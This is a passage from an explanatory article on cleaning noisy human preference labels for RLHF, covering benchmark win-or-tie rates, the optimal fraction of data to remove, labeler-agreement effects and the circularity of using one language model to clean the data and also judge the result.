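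| *Clean First, Align Later*, removing pairs by majority vote | Four datasets | Wins or ties, judged by GPT-4o | 65% to 77% |
| *Clean First, Align Later*, swapping the same labels | Four datasets | Wins or ties, judged by GPT-4o | 50% to 70% |
| Movva and colleagues, swapping 1,000 votes against refusals | Chatbot Arena | Safety score | 8.9% to 46.2% |

Cleaning often seems to help, but the gains don't show that it removed errors. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the highest rate of wins or ties in the benchmark (76% and 78%) came from a method that keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts without using the labels. Some of the benefit of other methods may also come from discarding dull or confusing prompts.

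The best amount of data to remove is weak evidence about the error rate. The researchers found that removing 20% to 30% usually worked best and noted that this matches the known noise in HH-RLHF. But removing 20%, 30% or 40% of HH-RLHF by reward gap gave win-or-tie rates of 67%, 68% and 66%. With 200 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about three points, so these differences could be due to chance.

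Removing every uncertain pair can also discard useful information. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) compares reward models trained on four sets of 2,000 pairs from the TL;DR data. The model trained on a mixed set, with a range of agreement between labelers, was more accurate than the model trained on the set with the most agreement. The set with the least agreement gave the least accurate model. Scores from the high-agreement model matched experts' ratings of factual consistency better (a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.22 for the mixed set at an early stage of training), while scores from the mixed-set model matched their ratings of relevance and coherence better.

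### When a language model judges the result

Suppose experts agree with all 1,000 labels in a dataset, and the longer answer wins in 500 pairs. A language model biased towards longer answers then cleans the data, switching 100 labels from the shorter answer to the longer one. A model trained on the new labels writes longer answers. When the language model that cleaned the data also judges the trained model, the trained model's win rate rises even though the cleaning added 100 errors.

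Using the same model to clean the data and judge the outcome doesn't guarantee a good result. In the benchmark, GPT-4o did both for one method, which won or tied only 47% to 73% of the time when it removed suspect pairs. But a judge can also prefer the same kinds of responses as the reward models that do the cleaning, as may have happened with HH-Clean.

The benchmark's two measures often conflict. In 24 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the win-or-tie rate judged by GPT-4o was above 50%, but the average reward was lower than with the original data. Ties explain some of this because they inflate the win-or-tie rate. The researchers also had people judge 50 HH-RLHF prompts, and their judgments agreed well with GPT-4o's. This check covered only one cleaning method, and people may share GPT-4o's preference for longer responses.

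The researchers acknowledge that without ground truth they can't measure how many errors a method finds or how many correct labels it removes, and they recommend building a benchmark with partly verified labels. It could include pairs in which the longer answer is known to be worse. A method that removes real errors would correct the labels that favour the longer answers in these pairs and keep those that favour the shorter ones.
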